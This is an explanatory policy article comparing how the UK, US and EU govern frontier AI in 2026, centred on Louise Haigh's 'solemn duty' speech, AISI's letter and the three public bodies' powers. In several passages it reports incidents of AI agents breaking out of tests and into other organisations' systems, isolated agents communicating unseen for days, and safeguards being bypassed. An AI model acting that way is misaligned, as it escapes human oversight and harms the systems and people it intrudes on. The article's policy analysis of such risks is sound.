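# The UK's "solemn duty" and guardrails on frontier AI, compared with the US and EU approaches

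## What was the "solemn duty" statement, and who governs frontier AI in each place?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and drafting contracts. A handful of companies build frontier models, most of them in the United States and China. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that examines these models. The EU also regulates developers through a statute, the AI Act, while the UK and the US have relied mainly on testing and on promises from the companies. In September 2026 a senior British minister, Louise Haigh, said that her government had a "solemn duty" to mitigate the risks of AI. Whether that language marks a distinct British approach depends on the measures that support it and how they compare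 with those in the US and the EU.

### The speech in Brighton

Haigh spoke on 15 September 2026 in Brighton, at the annual congress of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions. She was standing in for the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, whose father had died two nights earlier. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists her as First Secretary of State and Minister for the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. *Haigh warns of 'huge risk' from AI*, a report by the British radio station LBC, calls her the de facto deputy prime minister.

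The Cabinet Office published the text of *First Secretary of State Louise Haigh's speech to the Trade Union Congress* (2026) on the day she gave it. About ten sentences concern AI, between a passage on the government's record and one on Gaza. Haigh began with AI's benefits, which she said were better public services, stronger businesses and new science. She then said that people rightly worry about their jobs, their safety and the world their children are growing up in, and that the country should listen to warnings from those who build the technology. She saw "huge risks to our national security and society" if "the right guardrails" were missing. She said the problem crosses borders and Britain was ready to work on it with other countries. The speech became known for her next sentence: "We have a solemn duty to mitigate the risks", and to make sure that AI benefits society rather than harming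 it.

The passage names no bill, regulator, company or date. The transcript omits party-political remarks but marks each omission, and there are none in the part on AI, so the vagueness is Haigh's own. LBC's quotation differs slightly from the transcript, which the Cabinet Office presents as exact. LBC has "must heed" the warnings where the transcript has "should heed", but both include the "solemn duty".

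It is less clear who owes the duty, which the drafter of a statute would have had to specify. LBC took "we" to mean the government, which is the natural reading. But Haigh used "we" for the government, the labour movement and the country at different points in the speech, and her next sentence is about "our collective response".

The speech was grave partly because Haigh wanted to heed warnings that had come from inside the AI industry in the preceding days. On the Saturday before the speech, a whistleblower warned that people who build AI systems believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Heads of leading AI companies responded that development should slow down.

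LBC's report on the speech and its earlier preview, *UK will 'heed the warnings' about AI risks*, both contrasted her words with those of President Donald Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax" and mocked the idea of guardrails. The contrast is fair, but it is easy to draw because it only compares two politicians' rhetoric. Neither report mentions the European Union. That comparison is harder because the EU has put its view of its own responsibility into legislation, so a British statement about duty has to be compared with a regulation backed by fines. A government can express far more concern about AI than the US does while still requiring less of developers than the EU.

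### A declared duty and a statutory duty

"Duty" has a narrower meaning in law than it had in Brighton. A statutory duty is set by legislation that specifies who must do what, and courts or regulators can act on a breach. The Climate Change Act 2008, for example, places a duty on the government itself, requiring the Secretary of State to cut the UK's net emissions to a set level by 2050. In 2022 campaign groups persuaded the High Court that the ministers' plan fell short of what the Act required, and the court ordered a fuller one.

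Haigh's duty has none of these legal mechanisms. She declared it in a speech outside Parliament. The speech changed no Act and created no legal obligation for the government or any AI company. No court could decide whether ministers had mitigated the risks enough, because there is no standard to judge them against. English judges sometimes hold a public body to a promise under a doctrine called legitimate expectation, but they look for a clear and unqualified promise, and a general undertaking to mitigate risk would be very unlikely to qualify.

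Two days earlier, another minister, Housing Secretary Angela Rayner, had told LBC it was right that AI companies "have a duty of care" to make sure that what they develop is safe. The phrase sounds more legal than Haigh's because it comes from the law of negligence, under which people who suffer harm can sue. Rayner cited no law that puts such a duty on AI developers in particular, and her remark did not create one.

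A declared duty can still matter in politics, because MPs and unions can quote it to ministers later, and it may help lead to a bill. A month after Haigh, Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, came closer to promising one when he said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He also argued that laws need expert institutions behind them. His example was the laws Parliament passed to protect children in the mills, which achieved little because the state had nobody to enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors. The example also supports legislating, since those inspectors had an Act to enforce.

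### What counts as frontier AI, and what could go wrong

A statute on frontier AI would also have to specify which models it covers. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports that the British government's 2023 definition covers any highly capable general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. Because that standard rises as the technology improves, a model that qualified in 2023 had stopped qualifying long before the end of 2026, though its capabilities had not changed. This suits a discussion paper, but a developer who needs to know in advance whether a law applies needs a fixed threshold, and each legal text sets a different one.

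British ministers have named much the same dangers since 2023:

- Misuse is the broadest: people turn a model to harmful ends, as when fraudsters imitated bank officials with a live deepfake in a video call and stole $25 million, a case that Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, described in February 2025.
- In a cyber-attack, a model can write malicious code and find the weak points of a target's systems, and Kyle said that state-sponsored hackers were already using AI for both.
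- A model could help someone to make a biological weapon by supplying knowledge that until now took specialist training.
- Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways nobody intended and that people can no longer correct or stop it.

The risks of cyber-attacks and biological weapons usually involve a person misusing AI, while loss of control can happen without one. In 2026, incidents with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) made the distinction between loss of control and cyber-attack less clear.

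The official view of loss of control has changed most. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, called it the most unlikely of the dangers and told people not to lose sleep over it. On 30 November 2026 Burnham read MPs a much more pessimistic judgement from the government's testing institute, which was highly uncertain but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* adds that the institute saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

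Concerns about frontier AI extend beyond weapons and runaway systems. The UK government's 2023 press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists "societal harms" alongside misuse and loss of control, and Computer Weekly's account of the underlying paper includes disrupted labour markets and concentrated market power. These risks are closer to the concerns of the trade unionists in the hall. Paul Nowak, the TUC's general secretary, responded to Haigh by calling for workers to have more control over the technology.

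### The three public bodies

The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In the speech announcing it, Sunak said he would not rush to regulate because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government offered testing while it put off a law. Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025 and said its scientists would work on weapons, cyber-attack and threats to human control, and not on free speech or bias. The UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* describes the task as building up scientific evidence for policymakers, and it tells the institute to test models wherever they come from, open or closed. AISI also funds outside work, and a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions up to £27 million for research into keeping AI systems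 to their intended goals.

AISI is a research body, not a regulator. It tests models in partnership with the companies that make them, but it cannot order a company to do anything, including slow down development. Ministers sometimes talk as if it could. When LBC pressed Rayner on whether Britain would support a slowdown in AI development, she replied that this would be "a matter for the AI Security Institute".

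In the summer of 2026 Burnham broke up AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, said that responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. Two days later the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* specified the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that houses Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office, and where Haigh works. Neither document says when the move would be complete. By 23 September the Cabinet Office was announcing AISI's appointments, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). But on 30 November AISI's website still placed the institute in DSIT, on the page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which AISI's two directors,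 de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote and Burnham quoted to MPs. This is most likely an old page footer. If so, the minister who declared the solemn duty also heads the department responsible for AISI.

The American body has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025, the Trump administration dropped "safety" and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* recounts. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change fits an instruction that Morales (2026) reported on 30 September in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Some reports now use CAISSI, but CAISI is still the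 handier short form.

MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* describes CAISI as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models. CAISI is still part of the Department of Commerce, but CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report on 12 October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, after what a White House official called coordination problems with the department. The report relies on unnamed officials and describes a move that was still only planned.

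In the EU, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and is the only regulator among the three bodies. It can demand information from developers and evaluate their models, and the Commission can fine developers that break the rules.

The best budget figures come from the Associated Press (2026), which put CAISI's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget. That implies about $80 million for AISI. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) gave the same $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in May 2024, compared with $6.7 billion for the US Food and Drug Administration. Either the allocation has not changed in two and a half years or the 2026 figure is out of date.

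The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Government research body | Unit of a federal department | Commission department that applies the AI Act |
| Powers | Tests models in partnership with developers; cannot compel them | Evaluates models and works on standards; not a regulator | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can fine |
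| Budget | About $80 million a year (implied by the Associated Press) | About $10 million a year (Associated Press) | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Over 100 technical experts (Narayan, October 2026) | No confirmed figure | No confirmed figure |
| Parent body | Cabinet Office | Department of Commerce | European Commission |

AISI has about eight times CAISI's funding but cannot require a developer to hand over any documents. Influence depends on where developers are based as well as on funding and legal powers. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, admitted on the day of Haigh's speech that frontier technology comes mainly from the United States and China, so a British promise to mitigate its risks mostly concerns products that foreign companies design and train. CAISI has less money than AISI, but many of those companies are based in the United States, where it operates.

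### Three tests for the comparison

The three governments can be compared by what each says it owes the public, as shown in speeches, including Haigh's sentence, strategies and the opening recitals of laws. But it matters more what each government can compel a developer to do on a given date, and what happens if the developer refuses. Haigh did not address this in the speech.

It also matters whose safety a government puts first. "National security" can mean protecting the state against hostile powers and terrorists, and a government with that aim may want powerful models built quickly at home and kept from rivals. Public safety covers the people who use AI systems or lose work to them, whoever built them. Haigh named both national security and society without ranking them. Kyle had leaned towards security when he renamed the institute. In October 2026, Narayan said his "non-negotiable priority"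 was the safety of the British public.

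## How does each government describe its responsibility for AI risk?

Statements of purpose are weak evidence about what a government will do, because they are not binding and a minister can change them quickly. They do show which harms a government accepts as its concern and whom it expects to prevent them. The UK, US and EU have all changed their official positions on both points since 2023. Their statements only loosely fit the common view that Britain sits halfway between an American concern for growth and a European concern for safety.

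### Britain from 2023 to October 2026

Haigh's phrase "the right guardrails" had a precedent under a Conservative government. The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) on 27 October 2023, five days before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The paper warns that AI could pose significant risks "without appropriate guardrails" and lists nine practices for frontier developers. These include letting outsiders evaluate models, telling governments about safety incidents, protecting a model's trained parameters from theft, and preparing to pause development if a model crosses a risk threshold before the safeguards for it are ready. Many leading companies had already committed to six of the nine practices in July 2023.

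The officials took care not to require any of this. They called the list a "potential menu" for a very small number of organisations and wrote that the companies were "best placed" to decide which practices applied to them. They also wrote that innovation must not be "stifled", a verb President Trump used about AI three years later.

The UK government described its own job as understanding the risk, and left companies to reduce it. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives two reasons for the state's role. The first is that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because the tests need very sensitive knowledge. The second, which Sunak had also argued, is that good policy has to wait for understanding. The paper also admits that nobody is likely to be able to define a set of tests that would reliably catch every known risk, and it is hard to write a legal standard without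 such tests. This supports the government's modest view of its responsibility, but the companies lacked those tests too, and the government still left the choice of safeguards to them.

Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, gave the state a larger role. In the Munich speech where he renamed the testing institute, Kyle said that governments were "not passive bystanders" and had "a responsibility to use that agency to defend our democratic way of life". This is the closest forerunner of Haigh's sentence, but Kyle was more specific about what needed protecting: the British people, their way of life, and the country's sovereignty and stability. He said that losing control of advanced AI, particularly systems with human-like general abilities, would be catastrophic and that countries must avoid it "at all costs". He also reported that the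 institute had found that every model it tested was vulnerable to attempts to bypass its safeguards.

Kyle then assured his audience that the testing was "not a barrier to market access". This is hard to reconcile with "at all costs", since a test that cannot keep any model off the market is a small response to a catastrophe. He would probably answer, as he did elsewhere in the speech, that the better the government understands a risk, the better it can work with companies to fix it, and that businesses will only adopt technology they trust. But the public had little role beyond being protected. Kyle said the government could not discuss the results of its model tests publicly and would share them with allies.

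By April 2026 Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle, and her idea of control, unlike his, was about who owns the technology. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* summarises her speech at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. She said that five companies control 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, and that a country that depends on them gives up some control over its security and economy. She defined "AI sovereignty" as reducing that dependence where it matters most. Britain would back its own companies in fields where it was strong, draw up a plan for AI hardware, and set standards with other "middle power" nations. She rejected calls to pause AI development as "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. In the summary, the main harm is that Britain is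 left at the mercy of decisions taken elsewhere, and the danger from the models themselves hardly appears.

Burnham became Prime Minister in July, and the emphasis moved back during September. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that on 9 September, six days before Haigh's speech, Burnham told the Commons that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safer. A Cabinet Office spokesperson added that no country could tackle the risks alone. Haigh's speech combined the same points but used the graver word "duty".

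On 12 October, Narayan, the AI minister, called for machines that "leave us human beings in charge", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. He pointed to an OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian government website earlier in the year, and expected something similar to happen in Britain. Asked whether British safeguards were futile without the United States, which wanted companies to regulate themselves, he replied that Britain would keep working with its allies but would go further than they did wherever the safety of the British public required it. Until then, ministers had mostly described the duty as one that Britain shared with others, but Narayan described one that would apply even if the United States disagreed.

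### Burnham's evidence and the AISI letter

The fullest British statement came on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the body of select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked him about companies that use AI to improve AI. Burnham answered by reading from the letter that de Zoete and Burnikell had sent him from AISI the day before. Burnham's office published all four pages of the letter that afternoon, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

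AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and the directors saw evidence that this is speeding up development. They warned that human oversight could fall behind if this continues. The letter, as quoted by The Straits Times, describes existing safety techniques as having "significant limitations".

The directors called it "highly uncertain" how far the use of AI to build AI will go, and in particular whether AI could ever build a more capable successor with no human involvement, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. They believed that capabilities could outrun control, but called that conclusion "highly uncertain" too. It could hold even without recursive self-improvement, since oversight can fall behind while people still direct the research.

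Burnham was more confident than his scientists. He told the MPs that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", and in his office's press release he wrote of "a dangerous tipping point". The Straits Times attributes the "closer" remark to the AISI letter, but in Byrne's transcript it is Burnham's own comment, made between the two passages he read out. The difference matters because neither passage contains a claim about timing.

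Burnham also told the committee that organisations reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, in November than in the previous six months combined. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* also traces his warning to AISI's measurements. The length of cyber task that AI could complete by itself was at one point doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five. The figures are good evidence that AI is quickly getting better at hacking. They are much weaker evidence about self-improvement, and a count of reported attacks can also rise because victims have become more alert to AI.

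Burnham then set out four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls guardrails:

1. Control: AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham told the committee that this had to hold at every level.
2. Transparency: governments and the public learn about the risks, which means that developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
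3. Independent verification: experts from outside a company can check whether it is managing the risks. Burnham suggested that some might work inside the AI laboratories, an idea that his office left out of the written version.
4. AI for good: the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine, and kept away from bad actors. Burnham wanted developers to concentrate their models in the hands of "good actors".

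The 2023 list of safeguards already included the second and third guardrails, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Stated responsibility, however, has shifted from companies towards government. In 2023 the government thought the companies were best placed to choose their own safeguards, while in 2026 Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". The way the government asks companies to act has changed less. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered AISI's help with evaluation, but he did not say who would decide that a developer had fallen short or what would happen to it then.

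The other two guardrails are harder to apply. The first describes a result that, according to AISI, nobody has reliable evidence that they can achieve for much more capable systems. The fourth depends on someone telling good actors from bad. A company can attempt this when customers use a model through its servers, but it can do little when anyone may download the model's parameters.

Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed much of what his committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had recommended a fortnight earlier in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). But the committee also listed statutory powers to gain access to models and a power to stop among the gaps in British policy, and Burnham's four principles include neither. Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation, and said that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom here".

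### The United States before and after January 2025

Burnham said that even people in the AI companies were worried about the absence of guardrails, a word he called "President Trump's phrase". But Trump had used it to say that AI needed hardly any guardrails.

President Biden had earlier sounded much more like Burnham. On 30 October 2023, three days after the British paper on safety processes, he signed an executive order (an instruction from the president to the federal government) on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. He wrote that harnessing AI for good "requires mitigating its substantial risks", using the same verb as Haigh, and named fraud, discrimination, disinformation, the displacement of workers and threats to national security. His list of harms was longer than the one British officials used that week. He also assigned the work to federal agencies, whereas British officials had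 given companies a set of options. In autumn 2023, Britain's approach looked like the lighter of the two.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed a replacement, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. This policy also expresses a government's duty to its people, in this case to win the competition in AI. Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument at an international AI summit in Paris that February, the same week as Kyle's Munich speech, saying that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future.

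The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. It therefore treats rules that slow American companies as a help to their rivals, above all China, and makes clearing obstacles the government's first task. But the plan also says that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, in cyber-attacks and in the making of biological and chemical weapons, and it calls for federal experts to evaluate models for these risks. It acknowledges that researchers poorly understand how frontier models work inside, and proposes research into controlling them. Kyle had listed much the same risks in Munich five months earlier.

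Trump's own statements of September 2026 contain none of this. He called the warnings a "hoax", promised never to "stifle" AI, and wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts that post with Burnham's evidence. The post makes the president responsible, with his judgement as the only safeguard. It gives Congress, the courts and the testers no role, and it offers no way to tell whether the safeguard is working.

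The argument about China deserves more attention than the post. American restraint would not bind Chinese developers, and a hostile state with better AI could threaten Americans in ways that no domestic safety rule would prevent. Slowing down also reduces economic growth and delays medical and scientific work. Kendall made a similar argument for Britain when she rejected a pause.

The argument is much weaker when applied to loss of control. A system that escapes its developers' control endangers the country that built it, whether or not that country finished first, and a race leaves less time to find out whether control is possible. The administration also does not always act as if the race rules out cooperation. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that senior American and Chinese representatives met on 20 September and pledged further talks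 on AI safety. Trump's posts therefore don't fully represent his government's position, though no other official's statements carry more authority.

### The European Union

The EU set out its purpose in law, in Article 1 of the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The Act is meant to improve the working of the internal market and promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while supporting innovation and ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and the article expressly includes democracy, the rule of law and protection of the environment.

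The internal market comes first for a legal reason. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it a power, and the Act rests mainly on the power to replace differing national rules with common ones so that products can cross borders. The first recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the law's reasons, says the Act should stop member states from putting up their own barriers to AI. The Act, which people cite as the model of a safety-first approach, is therefore partly a trade measure. The treaties also leave national security to the member states, which helps explain why it is not among the Act's aims, although British and American speeches mention it often.

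The most useful passage on frontier models is Recital 110, which describes the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models. These include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, help with chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, harm to democratic processes, and problems of control, including models that copy themselves or train other models. The last item is close to what Burnham warned MPs about more than two years later. A recital imposes no obligation by itself, but courts can use it to interpret the articles that do.

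EU leaders also used this vocabulary early. On 13 September 2023, six weeks before the British paper, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that a global framework for AI should rest on "guardrails, governance and guiding innovation". She read out a warning from researchers and executives that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That warning is at least as grave as anything in Haigh's speech. The word "guardrails" was already common in talk about technology, so its use does not distinguish the British approach.

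Commission leaders then spent much of 2025 talking about burdens on business. In Paris that February, von der Leyen defended the Act as one set of safe rules in place of 27 national ones and promised to cut red tape. When large European companies asked for a delay in July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no stopping the clock, no grace period and no pause. Four months later, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. It called this simplification and argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. Civil society groups called it a retreat. Both descriptions have some merit, but the proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI and did not withdraw what the legislators had written about the most capable models.

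Von der Leyen's language on frontier risk hardened in 2026. On 21 September she endorsed a joint statement launched by the leaders of Finland and Norway, which appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories wrote that the rapid development of frontier models "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed", and mentioned AI systems that had recently got round safeguards in tests. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they wanted companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, carry out mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to agree common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution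 that could verify compliance and convene governments when AI systems cross set capability thresholds. They did not call for a slowdown, and they left the thresholds for later negotiation.

### Who owes the duty, to whom, and against what

The table sets the most recent official position in each place side by side, as of early December 2026.

| | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Elected governments set the direction; the government asks developers to cooperate | Companies regulate themselves; Trump offers the president as the guardrail | Developers, under duties in law that the Commission supervises |
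| For whom | The British public, and other countries through an international agreement | Americans, as a nation in competition with China | People in the EU as holders of rights, and businesses in the single market |
| Against which harms | Cyber-attack, misuse, loss of control | Losing the race; also cyber-attacks and weapons, in the Action Plan | Harm to health, safety, rights and democracy; for the most capable models, also weapons, cyber-attack and loss of control |

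Two of the largest American developers are closer to Burnham than to Trump on who should act. In written evidence to Byrne's committee in October, quoted by LBC, Anthropic wrote that "governments must set the rules" and OpenAI that democratic governments must ultimately determine them. Companies risk little by saying this while the rules remain unwritten, and large firms can afford compliance more easily than small rivals. Still, it is hard to argue that ministers are taking this responsibility from an industry that wants to keep it.

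Britain and the EU differ in substance over the range of harms they aim to prevent. The AI Act's aims include preventing harms to individuals, such as an AI system unfairly turning someone down for a job. British ministers speaking about frontier AI have mostly meant harms to the country as a whole, and Kyle told the testing institute not to work on bias. Narayan's promise of "keeping the British public safe" is therefore narrower than the one in Article 1 of the Act, although British equality and data protection law still apply to an employer's decision whether or not AI was used to make it. Haigh's mention of "society", to an audience of trade unionists, may have been an attempt to widen the promise. Burnham's four guardrails, two months later, do not mention jobs or discrimination.

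The UK and EU positions on the dangers of the most capable models are nearly the same. Burnham's guardrails and the statement that von der Leyen endorsed both include human control, openness about incidents and independent evaluation. The clearest difference is that the signatories wanted testing before deployment to be mandatory, while Burnham did not say it should be. Britain was not on the list of 22 signatories that Hindustan Times reported in September, but neither was France, so the list is a poor guide to who shares the European view. The British government may have been saving its effort for its own agreement under its G20 presidency, but that is a guess.

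The UK and US differ most in what their leaders conclude from the danger of AI. Burnham concluded that governments must urgently agree on limits, while Trump concluded that a strong president is enough. The difference is smaller in official documents. The American Action Plan and the British testing institute cover much the same weapons and cyber risks, and both governments want a large AI industry at home.

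It is too early to call Burnham's conclusion a settled British doctrine. He gave his evidence only seven months after Kendall's speech, with the same party in power throughout. The change may be due to the new Prime Minister or to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from several companies broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Burnham himself credited AISI and his conversations with the laboratories. If the incidents explain the change, the British position could shift again, in either direction, as new evidence emerges over the next year. Burnham may still agree with Kendall about a pause, since none of the four guardrails involves developers slowing down.

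## What can the British government make an AI developer do?

In early December 2026 Britain had no law written to let officials demand a frontier model for testing, hold back its release or halt its training. A developer that sells AI in Britain must obey the same consumer, data protection and financial laws as any other business, and regulators enforce them. But the government depends on the developer's cooperation to find out how dangerous the model itself is. Parliament was close to passing a cyber security bill with a clause on AI that would partly change this, but commentators disagreed sharply about how much the clause would let the government do.

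### Regulators that act where AI is used

In March 2023 the Conservative government decided to leave AI to existing regulators, each applying the laws it already enforced, and Labour kept that arrangement. The medicines regulator therefore deals with diagnostic software, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with a bank's lending model.

These regulators can get results from large American companies. When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reminded businesses that consumer law applies in full to AI products, however new the technology. It said providers must explain an agent's risks and give people meaningful control over what the agent can reach and do by itself. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* records that Meta changed Muse's terms and conditions to make them fairer to British consumers, and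 that the CMA promised enforcement if it found problems later. But the CMA's job is to protect customers from unfair dealing, and it has no remit to decide whether the underlying model is safe to release.

Data protection law also applies earlier, during training. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its models on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts after the Information Commissioner's Office raised concerns. It resumed three months later with a simpler way for users to object. So a British regulator can interrupt a model's training, but only over the handling of personal data. The same regulator might have no reason to intervene if a developer used only computer code to train a model for cyber-attacks.

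The financial regulators have done the most detailed work on AI and cyber-attacks, and they place the burden on the firms that might be attacked. On 23 November 2026 the FCA, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England began consulting on guidance for banks, insurers and other financial firms. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) explains that the guidance would add no new rules, but would set out how existing requirements on governance and resilience apply to cyber risk. Supervisors would use it to judge whether senior managers had taken reasonable steps. It would not cover the British branches of overseas firms, or the developer of a model used in an attack unless that developer was also a financial firm.

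Financial regulation can also reach suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" when much of the financial system depends on its services, and the Bank and the two other regulators then oversee those services together. Another edition of Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports five new designations and says the government expects the total to stay small. If enough banks depended on one developer's model, the Treasury could in principle designate that developer. But the regulators would oversee only the services it supplied to finance. They would be very concerned about an outage at the developer, but would have no mandate to examine whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

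Chatbots have exposed a gap in this arrangement. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted by 203 to 148 for an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill from Baroness Kidron, an independent peer. The amendment would have criminalised supplying a chatbot that promotes terrorism, or one that nobody had assessed for that risk. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson objected that the offences would catch people who had no intent and would apply only to companies based in the UK, de Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. Peers also backed the government's alternative, a power for the technology secretary to amend the Online Safety Act through later regulations. Kidron complained that this "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". In the autumn the government similarly asked Parliament for a power over frontier AI and left most of the detail for later.

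### Testing by consent

AISI examines AI models, but only with the developer's agreement. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. In 2025 the government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither is legally binding. The developer decides what AISI receives and when.

A developer may voluntarily give AISI extensive access. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September 2025 that they had given the institute versions of their models with safeguards removed, and unpublished details of how the safeguards worked. A tester who has only the public product can't easily tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or its safeguards are hiding one. With the safeguards removed, AISI can measure the ability directly, and then test how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards.

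The time available for testing is a weaker point. When AISI and its American counterpart published their tests of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, they cautioned that they had worked over a limited period with finite resources. Testers working under those limits may find a dangerous ability, but they can't be confident that there are no others.

If a company refuses to give AISI any access, AISI can study the public version after release, and ministers can complain. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing timely details of its safety testing. Google said it had kept its commitments. No British authority had the power to decide whether Google had broken the commitment, or to penalise the company if it had.

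A company that disagrees with AISI's findings can also release its model anyway. On 12 October 2026 Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). This instruction is right but not binding, and it leaves each developer to judge what counts as adequate control. Even without powers, a testing body can put pressure on a company by publishing what it finds. AISI publishes some evaluations, although Kyle refused in Munich to discuss results publicly.

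The arrangement has worked as well as it has because companies benefit from it. AISI employs specialists whom developers want to consult, and it can draw on secret government knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks. In October 2026 ministers chose to expand AISI. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an extra £120 million for the institute, and £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. More money should improve AISI's tests, but it doesn't oblige any developer to take part, and a developer that declines may be the one whose model most needs testing.

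Some peers tried to change this. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on statutory powers for AISI. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links the amendments to the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had communicated for days without anyone noticing. The incident is a strong argument for access during development because it happened in a test, before public release.

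### The law that Labour promised

In the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim more cautiously and included no AI bill. In November 2024 Kyle said a bill would turn the developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations.

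The government planned a narrow bill. In a 2025 House of Lords exchange, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, it said the bill would cover artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) and new, cutting-edge systems that span every regulator's remit. The bill would not cover tools for checking AI products or anything existing regulators could handle. This was a sensible division of labour because it would have filled the gap left by the CMA, the FCA and the other regulators without disturbing their work.

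No such bill had appeared by early December 2026. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that the government had worked on compulsory testing before release, but that the work lapsed under Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor.

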